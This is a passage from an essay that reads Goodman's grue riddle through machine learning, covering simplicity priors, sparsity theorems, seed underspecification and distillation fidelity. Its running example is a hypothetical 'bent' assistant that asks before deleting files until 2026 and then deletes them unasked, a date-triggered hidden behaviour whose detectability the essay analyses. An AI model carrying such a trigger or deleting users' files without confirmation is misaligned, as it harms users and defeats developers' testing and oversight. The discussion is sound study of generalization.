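The other two guesses also average one out of two, as does tossing a coin. The no-free-lunch theorem generalizes this. Let $Y$ be the set of all yes/no functions on some finite set of inputs, and let $a(L, y)$ be the accuracy of learner $L$ on the inputs outside its training data when $y$ is the true function. Then for every learner,

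$$\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y} a(L, y) = \frac{1}{2}$$

*How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?* (Lauc, 2018) sketches the proof. Every function has a partner that agrees with it on the training data and gives the opposite answer everywhere else. The learner sees the same data in both cases and makes the same predictions, so if it is 90 percent accurate on one function outside the training data, it is 10 percent accurate on the other. Its average accuracy over each pair is therefore 50 percent.

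Several well-known researchers, including David Wolpert, who proved the first no-free-lunch theorems, have described these theorems as versions of Hume's problem of induction. Lauc argues that they formalize Goodman's riddle instead. The theorems show that the data support too many conclusions, not that nothing can be learned from data. Each function has a partner, constructed just as grue is, that agrees with it on observed cases and reverses it on the rest. Lauc also restates Goodman's riddle in the same form, averaging over all possible languages instead of all functions.

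He seems right about how the functions are constructed, although Goodman needed only one awkward word and never asked anyone to give all functions equal weight. Equal weighting is the easiest part of the theorem to reject. Lauc notes that if only some functions are possible, the result holds only when the set of those functions has a special symmetry, which very few sets have. But anyone who rules functions out or weights them unequally already prefers some functions to others. The theorem also assumes there is a true function to score the learner against, so it doesn't bear on Kripke's puzzle.

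One way of extending the data can seem so obvious that people hardly notice they are choosing it over others. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example in arithmetic modulo 19, where numbers go from 0 to 18 and then start again. An unknown function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions do this, and they are split evenly among the 19 possible values at 0. Nearly everyone would guess $f(x) = x$, which gives 0 there, but $x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9$ fits the same three points and gives 9.

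The small number of straight lines, only 361, doesn't explain the preference for the first function, because the second belongs to an equally small family, the functions of the form $x^3 - 4x^2 + ax + b$. That family looks tailored to the data and the family of lines doesn't, but this is the same preference that needs explaining.

Experience cannot be the original source of the preference either. If straight lines have worked well in the past, expecting them to keep working is another induction, and Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same count applies to it. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution, which also bears on Quine's answer. In an infinite population of creatures, each is born to compute one function modulo 19. Every day they all receive one input, and only those that return the correct number survive. Suppose the first three inputs are 4, 8 and 11. If the original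 population contained every function equally often, only one in nineteen of the remaining creatures will survive a new input on the fourth day, so selection has not made them any better at new inputs.

Ebtekar and colleagues reply that real evolution never started from such a population. Molecules form simple computing machines more easily than complicated ones, so the bias existed from the start. That may explain how we came to expect green emeralds. But animals that grouped things by grueness would have done just as well in every test before the critical time, so survival would not show which grouping was right.

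### What twenty bits buy

Suppose, then, that we accept a preference for simplicity and measure a teacher's complexity by the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. A standard choice is to halve the prior probability for every extra bit. If the actual assistant $T$ takes $\ell$ bits and the bent teacher $T^*$ takes 20 more, the odds before anyone sees any data are

$$\frac{P(T)}{P(T^*)} = \frac{2^{-\ell}}{2^{-(\ell+20)}} = 2^{20} \approx 1{,}000{,}000$$

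Conversations dated 2027 can change these odds, although the ten million conversations can't. Suppose the developers can still query the service that supplied their data, though they see only its text. They put a 2027 date at the top of a conversation and ask the service to delete a file. If the actual assistant would delete the file without asking 1 percent of the time and the bent teacher would do so 99 percent of the time, each such deletion multiplies the odds in favor of the bent teacher by 99.

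| Deletions without asking | Odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 to 1 for the actual assistant |
| 1 | about 10,600 to 1 for the actual assistant |
| 2 | about 107 to 1 for the actual assistant |
| 3 | about even |
| 4 | about 92 to 1 for the bent teacher |

A stronger preference for simplicity does not take much more evidence to overturn. The ten characters "if y>2026:" take 80 bits at eight bits each. If the bend adds 80 bits to the rule's length, the initial odds against it are about $10^{24}$ to 1, and 13 deletions are enough to overturn them. A preference for simplicity therefore does little harm to prediction when it is wrong, provided that somebody observes the new region.

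The million-to-one odds also apply to only one bend. There could be a million different bends, on other dates or for other requests, that each take 20 bits to specify, and together they would be about as probable as the straight teacher. Because they bend in different places, most of these teachers would still ask before deleting a file in January 2027. The developers can therefore be much more confident that the teacher doesn't have this particular exception than that it has no exceptions at all.

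### A language with grue in it

Goodman's reply to an appeal to simplicity is that which teacher needs the extra bits depends on the language. In a programming language with a basic command for bent-careful behavior, the bent teacher needs no clause about dates. To describe a teacher that always asks, a programmer has to write "bent-careful until the end of 2026, and the reverse afterward". If this clause adds 20 bits to the description, the odds are now a million to one in favor of the bent teacher. Programmers using the two languages could have the same ten million conversations as evidence and still disagree about the odds by a factor of $2^{40}$, about a trillion.

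According to a well-known theorem, the shortest programs for the same thing in any two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the languages. A programmer who needs "careful" a thousand times can define it once and reuse the definition, so the choice of basic words matters little in a very long description. But the difference between the assistant and the bent teacher is only 20 bits, and a translator can easily be longer than that.

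Ebtekar and colleagues argue more generally that any prior can be presented as a preference for simplicity, because one can design a code that gives short names to whatever the prior favors. They replace simplicity with accessibility. A hypothesis is accessible to someone if a short program can find or build it from the information that person already has, which may include programming languages, libraries and scientific theories. The text of *Hamlet*, for example, is long, but a person with an internet connection can point to it with a short command, and one who knows the play by heart needs only its title.

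They prove that a predictor built on this idea is hard to beat. Let $q$ be everything the observer has access to, and let $M^q$ be a predictor that mixes all programs with access to $q$, giving shorter ones more weight. Let $L$ be a predictor's total loss on the data $x$. For any rival predictor $\mu_p$ with code $p$,

$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \le MI^q(p:x) + c$$

Here $MI^q(p:x)$ is the information about the data that the rival's code contains and the observer lacks, and $c$ is a constant that depends only on the reference computer. A rival can do much better only if its code already contains such information. No computer can run $M^q$ exactly, so it is an ideal to approximate.

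The result gives people a good reason to predict with the concepts they have. They can't be sure of success, as Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge, but no method available to them would do much better. The result is weaker support for the claim that a student is imitating the most accessible teacher consistent with its training data. That teacher may be different for the developers than for a community that speaks of grue, and accessibility could also be measured relative to the student's own starting weights. If it is measured relative to the observer's information, different observers may have to judge the same student by different standards.

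### Counting features

Another way to avoid depending on vocabulary is to count the features a rule uses. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) treats each input as a list of features, such as the color of a pixel or the time of an observation, and calls a rule sparse if it depends on only a few of them. In the paper's version of the emerald case, the features are the time $t$ and $e$, which is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The rule has to return 1 for green and 0 for blue. The green rule always returns $e$, so it depends on one feature. The grue rule returns $e$ before the critical time $T$ and $1 - e$ from then on, so it depends on both. Similarly, the bent rule has to use the date, which a rule for always asking before a deletion can ignore.

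Their main theorem says when sparse rules carry over to unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the true rule uses at most $k$ of $n$ features, and a learner sees

$$m \ge C\,\frac{d + k\log n}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon}$$

random examples, where $C$ is a constant and $d$ measures how flexible the rules are (it is the largest number of inputs that rules on $k$ features can label in every possible way). Then, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, every rule on at most $k$ features that fits the examples will agree with the true rule on at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of new inputs. The learner doesn't need to know in advance which features matter. The term $k \log n$ is the price of searching for them, and it is a low one, since going from a thousand features to a million only doubles it.

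The features that the true rule uses and those that the learned rule uses must together have the same distribution in the new inputs as in the training data, though the inputs can be very different in most other respects. Aaronson and colleagues use a network that learns to tell cats from dogs to show why the condition must include the learned rule's features. In every training photo, the top-left pixel happens to be red. The network may have learned to recognize cats, or to recognize cats when that pixel is red and swap the answers when it isn't. Both rules fit all the training photos. If the next photo shows a cat but has a yellow pixel in that corner, the second rule labels the cat a dog, even though cats look the same as before.

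For the assistant, the date is like the pixel. If the actual teacher ignores the date and the student has learned to ignore it too, the theorem's guarantee can extend to conversations in 2027. If the student has learned the bent rule, the guarantee covers only conversations with the same range of dates as the record. The theorem doesn't determine which rule the student will learn. Limiting the student to rules that use one feature would exclude the bent rule, but this is safe only if the true rule also uses just one feature, which can't be determined from the ten million conversations.

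Aaronson and colleagues also tested sparsity on census data from 2024. They trained a simple statistical model to predict which Californians earned more than $50,000 a year, using up to 711 columns of information, then tested it on Texans. With about 100 columns, the model was 87.5 percent accurate on new Californians and 86.8 percent accurate on Texans. With about 700, accuracy was practically the same in California but fell to 77.3 percent in Texas. With only eight, accuracy in Texas was 81.7 percent, so the sparsest models were not the best. Aaronson and colleagues describe the link between sparsity and accuracy in Texas as an association, since they could not check the theorem's condition without knowing which features determine income.

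### Whether the features bring the riddle back

The number of features a rule needs depends on which features somebody has chosen, so Goodman's trick with words works just as well with features. If we replace $e$ with a feature $g$ that equals $e$ before time $T$ and $1-e$ afterward, the grue rule is just $g$, while the green rule needs both $g$ and the time.

Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity depends on this choice, and offer a second version of the theorem that counts directions in the space of inputs instead of individual features. Rotating the features or mixing them in fixed proportions makes no difference to this version. But $g$ flips at a threshold, so it is not a mixture of $t$ and $e$ in fixed proportions, and the second version does not rule it out. They assume that experience comes already divided into features, as it is into sight and hearing.

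For a language model the assumption has some appeal, because the software delivers the input as a list of tokens with the date in its own place at the top. A rule that ignores the date tokens differs from one that uses them, whatever we call the two rules. An engineer could still write software that swaps the token numbers for "delete" and "keep" when the date is after December 31, 2026, and a rule of always asking would then have to depend on the date. Nobody builds software like that, but if this is why the ordinary tokens count as the real features, the answer depends on engineers' habits, and we are back to something like entrenchment.

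Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, looks for a firmer basis in measurement. A single direct measurement yields a value with a margin of error. A thermometer may show 20 degrees give or take one, but never "either about 20 or about 30". Suppose someone measures the color of an emerald around the critical time $t$, using a slightly uncertain clock. Her result is one unbroken region in terms of color and time, with the color near green and the time near $t$. The same result splits in two in terms of grue and bleen, because the stone is grue if she looked just before $t$ and bleen if she looked just after. Scorzato concludes that nobody measures grue directly.

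Scorzato considers the objection that someone might build a grue detector. He replies that the detector must either have a larger margin of error than ordinary instruments, which makes the grue theory less accurate, or measure some new physical quantity, which makes the theory longer. He therefore defines a theory's complexity as the length of its shortest formulation, counting only formulations that are logically equivalent and let people measure the same things to the same precision. On this definition the grue theory is more complex in every language.

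The argument about uncertain clocks doesn't transfer easily to the assistant, because its software reads the date as text, without any margin of error. But another of Scorzato's points does apply. Long after the critical time, a person who finds a green emerald can't tell whether it is grue unless somebody recorded when it was first seen. Similarly, someone who reads a log without dates can see that a reply was careful but not whether it was bent-careful. This is a real asymmetry between the two descriptions. However, Scorzato is explaining which theories scientists regard as legitimate, and he explicitly declines to argue that those theories are more likely to succeed. We would need a further argument to show that they set the standard for a student.

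Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, try to do without a special class of properties. They ask which predictions would be reliable if the sample were random and the objects were the same whether or not anyone sampled them. A green emerald would have been green even if nobody had picked it, so the share of green stones in a large random sample is a good guide to the share in the rest. On Goodman's definition, though, a green emerald that is grue because somebody examined it in time would not have been grue if left in the ground. This difference doesn't depend on which words are basic. Natural properties matter in their account mainly when the sample is small.

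Their approach works well against a teacher that asks for confirmation only in the ten million recorded conversations, but not against the teacher that changes in 2027. Bent-carefulness doesn't depend on sampling, because a conversation from 2026 would have had that date whether or not the company recorded it. The other condition fails because the company drew no conversations from 2027. A random sample from both years would have exposed the bent teacher.

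Thorn and Schurz object that banning rules that mention particular dates or places would exclude too much. A researcher who takes a random sample from a large group and finds that a tenth of the sample were born in France can reasonably expect about a tenth of the group to have been born there, although "born in France" mentions a particular place. The ban would also allow some properties it should exclude. For example, a property can consist of a very long list of exact descriptions, one for each thing in the sample, followed by "or blue", without mentioning any dates or places.

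### Features that people do not see

Quine's answer relied on human perception to determine what is natural, but a different standard may apply to neural networks. Buckner's main evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. In one famous case, a change invisible to people made a network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. Experiments from 2019 that Buckner discusses found that networks trained only on adversarial images did well on new, ordinary photos. This was evidence against researchers' initial assumption that the fooled networks had learned random noise in their training data. Training networks on data without the features that people cannot perceive made them harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photos.

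Some of the networks' features look like nonsense to people but seem to predict well. Buckner points out that Quine never showed that only properties natural to humans are projectible, and that Quine expected mature sciences to leave the inborn sense of similarity behind. But Buckner does not conclude that the networks' features are more natural than ours, because they could be artifacts, like lens flares in a photograph, which carry real information about where the light was but are partly produced by the lens. He suggests checking whether networks of different designs find the same feature, and whether changing the feature changes anything else in the world.

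If the most natural teacher is the one that looks most natural to people, then a student that generalizes using a feature people cannot see is making mistakes, even if its actual teacher used the same feature. Lewis's version avoids this result because he holds that naturalness does not depend on the observer. But people may then be unable to tell which of the teachers consistent with the data is the most natural. Experiments can measure which features networks prefer, but a network's preference would not by itself make those features natural in Lewis's sense.

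### Teachers with exceptions

Real rules often have exceptions. Suppose the company that runs the assistant lets administrators delete files without confirming, but no administrator appears in the ten million conversations. If the simplest teacher consistent with those conversations asks everyone for confirmation, a student that asks an administrator has matched that teacher perfectly. But the actual assistant would have deleted the file, so most people would say the student had copied the assistant imperfectly. Exceptions tied to dates are just as ordinary. For example, an assistant that prepares invoices may have to switch to a new tax rate on January 1, 2027.

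A defender of simplicity can question whether the exception makes the actual teacher more complex. The data contain the assistant's exact probabilities in ten million conversations, and the shortest program that reproduces all of them might have to include the assistant's weights in some compressed form. If the weights themselves produce the special treatment of administrators, the program needs no extra code for it, and removing it would make the program longer. The same would be true of the bug that makes the assistant delete files on February 29, 2028.

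This reply depends on where the exception is. If a separate program checks each user's name against a list and sends administrators to a different model, the recorded conversations don't depend on the list or the other model, and leaving both out makes the teacher simpler. Nobody can check the general claim about weights, because no method can find the shortest program in every case.

The four deletions in the earlier example raise a further problem for the bolder view. After seeing them, the developers should believe that a bent teacher supplied their data. But if they don't add the new conversations to the training data, the student and its record don't change, so neither does the simplest teacher consistent with that record. The bolder view then implies that the student is still imitating a straight teacher, even though the developers now have good reason to think that teacher never existed.

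Defenders could weaken the view and treat simplicity only as evidence about which teacher produced the data. Simplicity would then be a sensible but fallible guide to the student's training history. They could also keep the bolder view, that the simplest teacher is the one imitated, for cases that history leaves open, such as whether the assistant's persona was careful or bent-careful. But for the assistant with the exception for administrators, the shortest description that fits the record is "a careful helper", while the assistant's behavior fits the longer "a careful helper, except with administrators".

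## Whether students trained on the same outputs behave alike elsewhere

Suppose a hundred companies each train a student on the assistant's ten million conversations, changing only the random seed. If all hundred students handled administrators, new tax years and deletion requests in 2027 the same way, the puzzle would matter little in practice. Philosophers could still ask which teacher sets the standard, but an engineer who had tested one student would know what to expect from the rest. If the students match the record equally well but behave differently elsewhere, the record doesn't determine the teacher in practice either, and something as trivial as the order of the training examples may determine what a student does.

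### When finite data are enough

Sometimes a few examples determine a function's value everywhere else. Two points determine a straight line, and in general $d+1$ points determine a polynomial of degree at most $d$. If $f$ has degree at most 2, with $f(0)=1$, $f(1)=2$ and $f(2)=5$, then $f(x)=x^2+1$ and $f(100)$ must be 10,001.

This depends on the limit on the degree. Without it, every function of the form

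$$x^2+1+c\,x(x-1)(x-2)$$

fits the same three points, because the extra term is zero at 0, 1 and 2. At 3 the function equals $10+6c$, which can be any number. A quus-like function that equals $x^2+1$ below 57 and 5 from there on is not a polynomial at all, so any limit on the degree excludes it before anyone has looked at the data. Someone who knows that a polynomial of degree at most 2 produced the points can rightly ignore these rivals, but she didn't learn that from the three points.

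*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Kording, 2020) proved that an observer can often recover the weights of a network of rectified linear units from its outputs alone. These units are neurons that output zero until their input passes a threshold and then rise in a straight line. The graph of such a network looks like folded paper, with a crease wherever a neuron switches on or off. By choosing inputs that locate the creases, the observer can work out the neurons' weights. However, the observer can't tell whether a network with one neuron computes $\max(0, 2x-6)$ or $2\max(0, x-3)$, since both are zero up to $x = 3$ and then climb with a slope of 2. Nor can the observer tell in which order a larger network lists its neurons. These differences, called the network's symmetries, never affect an output.

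The observer has to know what kind of network she is querying, and her queries have to reach the creases. If she had tried only inputs below 3, every answer would have been zero. The conversations from 2026 and earlier may be like those inputs. If some part of the teacher becomes active only when the date is 2027, the record contains no information about that part's weights.

### Identifying a language and producing its sentences

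E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) asks whether a learner that keeps receiving examples must eventually find the right rule. The learner has a list of possible languages, each a set of strings. It sees strings from one of them, one at a time, and guesses the language after each. Every string in the language turns up sooner or later. The learner identifies the language if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes.

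Gold showed that this is impossible even for some simple lists. For example, let the strings be whole numbers, including negative ones, and let the candidates be "all numbers from $-n$ upward", for each $n$, and "all numbers". An opponent shows the learner 0, 1, 2 and so on until it guesses "from 0 upward", which it must eventually do because that could be the right answer. The opponent then shows −1 and continues with positive numbers until the learner guesses "from −1 upward", then shows −2, and so on. Every whole number eventually appears, so the right answer is "all numbers", but the learner never stops changing its guess.

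Producing new strings from the language is much easier. In this example the learner can name any number larger than those it has seen, since all the candidates contain it. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) proved that a learner can eventually do this for any numbered list of infinite languages. Their method checks a growing stretch of the list and discards the languages that contradict the examples. Among the rest, it finds those that lie inside every remaining language earlier on the list, and takes a new string from the last of these. The true language eventually passes this test, and any later language that passes must lie inside it, so from then on every new string belongs to the true language.

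A student could therefore produce acceptable text indefinitely without having identified the teacher. But the learner in this theorem chooses its own strings and can keep to a small, safe part of the language, whereas a student has to reply to whatever a user types. The theorem also assumes that the learner eventually sees every string in the language. A record that stops in 2026 doesn't meet this assumption, however many conversations it contains.

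### Changing only the seed

Neither theorem covers ordinary training, which stops after finitely many examples and doesn't work through a list of candidates. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) was the first large demonstration of what ordinary training does. A training procedure is underspecified, in the paper's sense, if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Those models may still behave differently on data from elsewhere.

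Fifty ResNet-50 image classifiers, trained on the ImageNet photo collection and differing only in their random seed, averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on ordinary test photos, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photos, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's score on the ordinary photos barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

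They also counted how often two of these networks gave different answers to the same photo. The table includes a larger model, BiT, which had already been trained on a much bigger collection before they trained it further on ImageNet 30 times. ObjectNet contains photos of familiar kinds of objects in unfamiliar settings and positions.

| | Accuracy, ImageNet | Pairs disagree, ImageNet | Accuracy, ObjectNet | Pairs disagree, ObjectNet |
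|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 16.0% | 25.9% | 50.9% |
| BiT | 86.2% | 6.4% | 52.0% | 25.3% |

The networks disagree much more on the unfamiliar photos, but they still share many answers. Two typical ResNet-50s give the same answer to 49.1 percent of the ObjectNet photos but classify only 25.9 percent correctly, so they must give the same wrong answer to at least 23 percent. With more than a hundred kinds of objects, that is far too often to be chance, so something besides the seed affects how these networks generalize from their training data.

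Networks trained from different seeds could agree without having learned what their developers wanted. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted the diagnoses in the training photos, so using them would help any network trained on those photos. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish shared failures like this from underspecification, where networks with the same training fail differently.

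In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) took image networks pretrained on captioned pictures and trained them to judge whether two objects were the same. Every run started from the same weights, so only the order of the training pictures varied. They trained one network on squiggles with five seeds and tested it on handwritten characters, colored shapes and photographs. The median score was above 96 percent on all three, but one seed did much worse on all of them. The five seeds of another network, trained on handwritten characters, split three to two. Five are too few to estimate how often seeds diverge, and the other networks did not split so cleanly.

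Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (September 2026) found a larger gap between familiar and unfamiliar data in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, they adapted a model with a two-billion-weight decoder to 460 hours of clear speech six times, with the same starting weights but different seeds. On held-out recordings of the same kind, the six error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of one another. On Common Voice, a different collection, they ranged over 8.57 points, and the seed with the lowest error rate on the familiar recordings had the highest on Common Voice.

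More data may not make the students agree. Ginjala and colleagues studied how the amount of training data changes the seed's influence, mainly on differences in error rates between groups of speakers. Increasing the data from 100 hours to 460, all of it clear speech, raised the variation between seeds by 37 percent. The seed's influence on most of these differences fell when the data grew from 460 hours to 960, but that step also added more varied speech. The results do not fully separate the effect of quantity from that of variety, but they give little reason to expect that another ten million conversations from 2026 would make students agree about 2027.

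### Two rules that fit every training sentence

Goodman's puzzle requires two rules that fit all the data but disagree elsewhere. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers on a dataset with this property, where the task is to turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a network should produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It can do this by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or by moving the auxiliary of the main clause (the hierarchical rule, which is correct in English). Every training question fits both rules, but the rules give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

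The students trained from all 50 seeds scored 100 percent on familiar kinds of sentences. How they handled the sentence about the unicorn who doesn't sing depended partly on which statements they had also been trained to copy unchanged. With some sets of statements, all 50 failed to learn the hierarchical rule. With certain mixtures, the runs that stabilized scored close to either 100 percent or 0 percent on the sentences that separate the rules, so changing the seed alone could change which rule a student followed.

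In other runs, accuracy on the separating sentences rose and fell throughout training while scores on familiar sentences stayed perfect. Developers who stopped one of these runs at a different point could have ended up with a student that behaved quite differently, and their usual tests would not have revealed the difference.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found similar clusters in arithmetic. They trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds on sums with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many network sizes, the runs split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. As the networks got larger, a larger share of runs did well. This suggests some caution about the accuracies that Barman and colleagues reported for long sums, because an average over three runs can hide such a split.

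Training with different seeds shows only the solutions that training happens to reach. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) searched for others by training several networks together and penalizing any two that responded to the same features of an image. In one experiment, three networks gave the same answers to most training and validation questions about photos while relying on different parts of the photos. This shows that networks of ordinary size can implement rival solutions, whereas most of the consistent teachers are only mathematical objects. Because the penalty made the networks differ, the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would find all three solutions.

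Teney and colleagues also try to measure underspecification. They take the largest group of models that fit the data and disagree with one another on nearly every unfamiliar input, and divide its volume by that of all available models. Taken literally, this doesn't work for the yes/no tasks they define it for. If models A and C each disagree with B almost everywhere, A and C must agree almost everywhere, so the group can't contain more than two distinct models. A usable version would have to require less disagreement.

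### Language models

Training a large language model from scratch fifty times would be very expensive, so the evidence comes from small models or from repeating only the last stage of training. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained the Pythia language models with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these models' predictions across seeds. Early in training, the models became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then diverged sharply as they began to use context, although all of them were getting better at predicting text. Later, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had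 started. On rare words, the models finished further apart than they had been before training. The test text was of the same kind as the training data, so seeds can matter even on in-distribution inputs.

Some of the divergence may come from runs that went wrong. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports that the 410-million-weight models with seeds 3 and 4 are much further from the others, and that both had sudden jumps in loss during training. Fehlauer and colleagues include seed 3 in their sample, so they may overstate how far apart normal runs are at that size.

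Larger models are often more consistent, though not always. Zhao and colleagues replaced the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random weights 80 times, then trained each version on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up a tenth of the data, the models split into two clusters. One scored almost zero on a multiple-choice test because its models didn't answer in the required format, while the other scored at least as well as guessing. All 80 versions of a model three times as large avoided this failure. When Ginjala and colleagues repeated their speech experiment with an eight-billion-weight model, the spread on Common Voice fell to 2.66 points over three seeds, but that was still more than 40 times the spread on familiar recordings.

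*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a bigger difference in a model with 35 billion weights. Three training runs that differed only in their seeds scored 56.2, 35.6 and 54.0 on logic problems. The lowest-scoring run also left out the requested answer line 41 percent of the time, against 10 and 3 percent for the others, so formatting may explain part of its low score. All three wrote their reasoning entirely in Greek and at similar length. Students can therefore behave alike in one aspect of a task and differ widely in another, and testing only the first would not reveal the difference.

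### How closely students match their teachers

None of these experiments involved copying another model's outputs. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues studied distillation in the most favorable case, where the student has the same design as its teacher. A perfect copy is possible in that case because the student could end up with the teacher's weights. They measured fidelity mainly as the share of inputs on which the two models' top answers agree.

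Fidelity on new images rose above 99 percent for a small network that reads handwritten digits, once the student had enough examples. It stayed below 80 percent for ResNet-56 networks that sort photos into a hundred categories, even after Stanton and colleagues added 50,000 synthetic images to the training data.

Stanton and colleagues put most of the blame on optimization, meaning that training failed to find weights that matched the teacher even on the training images, rather than on data that might not distinguish faithful students from unfaithful ones. When they rotated, flipped and recolored the images during training, the student agreed with its teacher on only about 60 percent of the altered images it was learning from. In a simpler experiment with a smaller network, training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised agreement on the training images only from 79 to 83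 percent. When they started the student from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights, agreement came close to 100 percent if the teacher's share was at least 37.5 percent. At 25 percent or less, the student settled on a worse solution.

So far we have assumed that the student matches its record perfectly, but these results show that a real student may not. If such a student deletes a file in January 2027, part of the cause may be that the record doesn't determine how to behave in 2027, and another part may be that training didn't reproduce even the behavior the record contains.

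Fidelity is also limited evidence of which teacher a student learned from. If one model is right about 95 percent of test photos and another about 75 percent, they must agree on at least 70 percent, even if they are unrelated. To allow for this, Stanton and colleagues compared each student with one that had learned from a different teacher. Students often agreed with a teacher they had not learned from nearly as much as that teacher's own student did. Much of the agreement apparently came from both models being right about the photos. This is a problem for the view that a student is imitating whichever teacher its behavior fits best, since that could easily be a teacher it never learned from.

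The students were sometimes more accurate than their teachers. Developers may welcome this, but it means the students failed to copy their teachers exactly.

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues returned to the question in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (October 2025), varying how much data the student received. Agreement between student and teacher was again below 100 percent in every case. But students that matched their teachers more closely gained more from distillation, so they concluded that fidelity matters for performance, though it need not be perfect.

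They also compared students trained from three seeds on parts of CIFAR-10, a small image collection. Students that learned from a teacher's probabilities represented the images more similarly to one another than students that learned from plain labels did. Distillation seems to reduce the effect of the seed on these students, at least on their internal representations. It may not do so for text, because the distilled language models' internal representations often resembled their teacher's less than those of models trained without a teacher did.

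### What exact probabilities add

Lanzillotta and colleagues' results show how much information a teacher's probabilities can carry. With a tenth of the images in CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, students trained on the correct labels reached 35.4 percent accuracy, and students trained on a teacher's probabilities reached about 60.8 percent. Adding a little probability spread evenly over the wrong labels improved on the correct labels by only 0.4 points, so the large gain depended on which wrong labels the teacher gave more probability. For example, if the teacher gives "fox" some probability for a picture of a wolf, the student learns something about foxes too.

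Exact probabilities narrow the set of consistent teachers for a similar reason. If a log records only that the assistant asked for confirmation, the teacher could be one that asks 90 percent of the time or one that asks 60 percent of the time. The exact probabilities from a single conversation rule out one of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each position in a text supplies, in theory, 49,999 independent numbers. The real figure is smaller because a typical language model computes all its next-token probabilities from a few thousand internal values, but ten million conversations still supply more numbers than most models have weights.

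If someone knew the teacher's exact design, as Rolnick and Kording's observer knows the kind of network she is querying, this many numbers might nearly determine the weights that affected the recorded conversations. But all the numbers concern the sampled texts, so the bent teacher still fits them exactly.

### What a split would count for

Two of Qin and colleagues' students had the same training data and perfect scores on familiar sentences, but one produced "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the other produced "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The four views about imitation imply very different interpretations of this result.

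If a student's behavior determines which teacher it is imitating, the two students are imitating different teachers and neither has made a mistake. Testing them on more sentences is then the right way to find out which teacher each one is imitating. Because students trained from different seeds behave differently, the record alone doesn't determine the teacher. If students from every seed had behaved alike, the record and the training procedure together would have determined it.

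If the correct rule is the one used to produce the training sentences, the student that follows the linear rule is wrong, because the researchers generated the sentences with a hierarchical grammar. It would still be wrong if all 50 seeds followed the linear rule, as they did with some of the training sets. On this view, the relevant evidence is the program that generated the sentences, and the number of students that follow each rule doesn't matter.

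If the simplest rule is the correct one, the student that produces grammatical sentences could be the one making the mistake, because "move the first auxiliary" is shorter than any rule that first has to find the main clause. A linguist whose language has a single word for "main auxiliary" might disagree about which rule is simpler. Training more students would settle the dispute only if both sides had already agreed to measure simplicity by what networks learn.

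The skeptic who thinks no fact decides which teacher a student is imitating doesn't need the students to disagree, but their disagreement helps him answer one reply. Someone might propose that a student's standard is whatever extension the training procedure always produces from its data. When students trained with different seeds disagree, there is no such extension. When all 50 agree on the linear rule, the proposal makes that rule the standard, even though the researchers used a different rule to write the data.

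## Which extensions of the training data neural networks prefer

With some sets of training sentences, all 50 of Qin and colleagues' students followed the linear rule, although the hierarchical rule fit every training question just as well. Something in the networks, or in the way they learn, favored one extension of the data over the other. People who think a student imitates the simplest consistent teacher might hope to use this to answer Goodman's objection that simplicity depends on the language in which people describe the rules. If all networks lean toward the same extensions, we can define the simplest extension as the one that networks reach most easily, without having to choose a language.

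For this to work, the preference has to be strong enough to outweigh an enormous number of rival extensions, and regular enough for different networks to share it. It should also roughly match what people call simple, or there would be little reason to describe it as a preference for simplicity. (A network "prefers" an extension, in this sense, if training produces that extension more often than others.)

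### Functions that random networks compute

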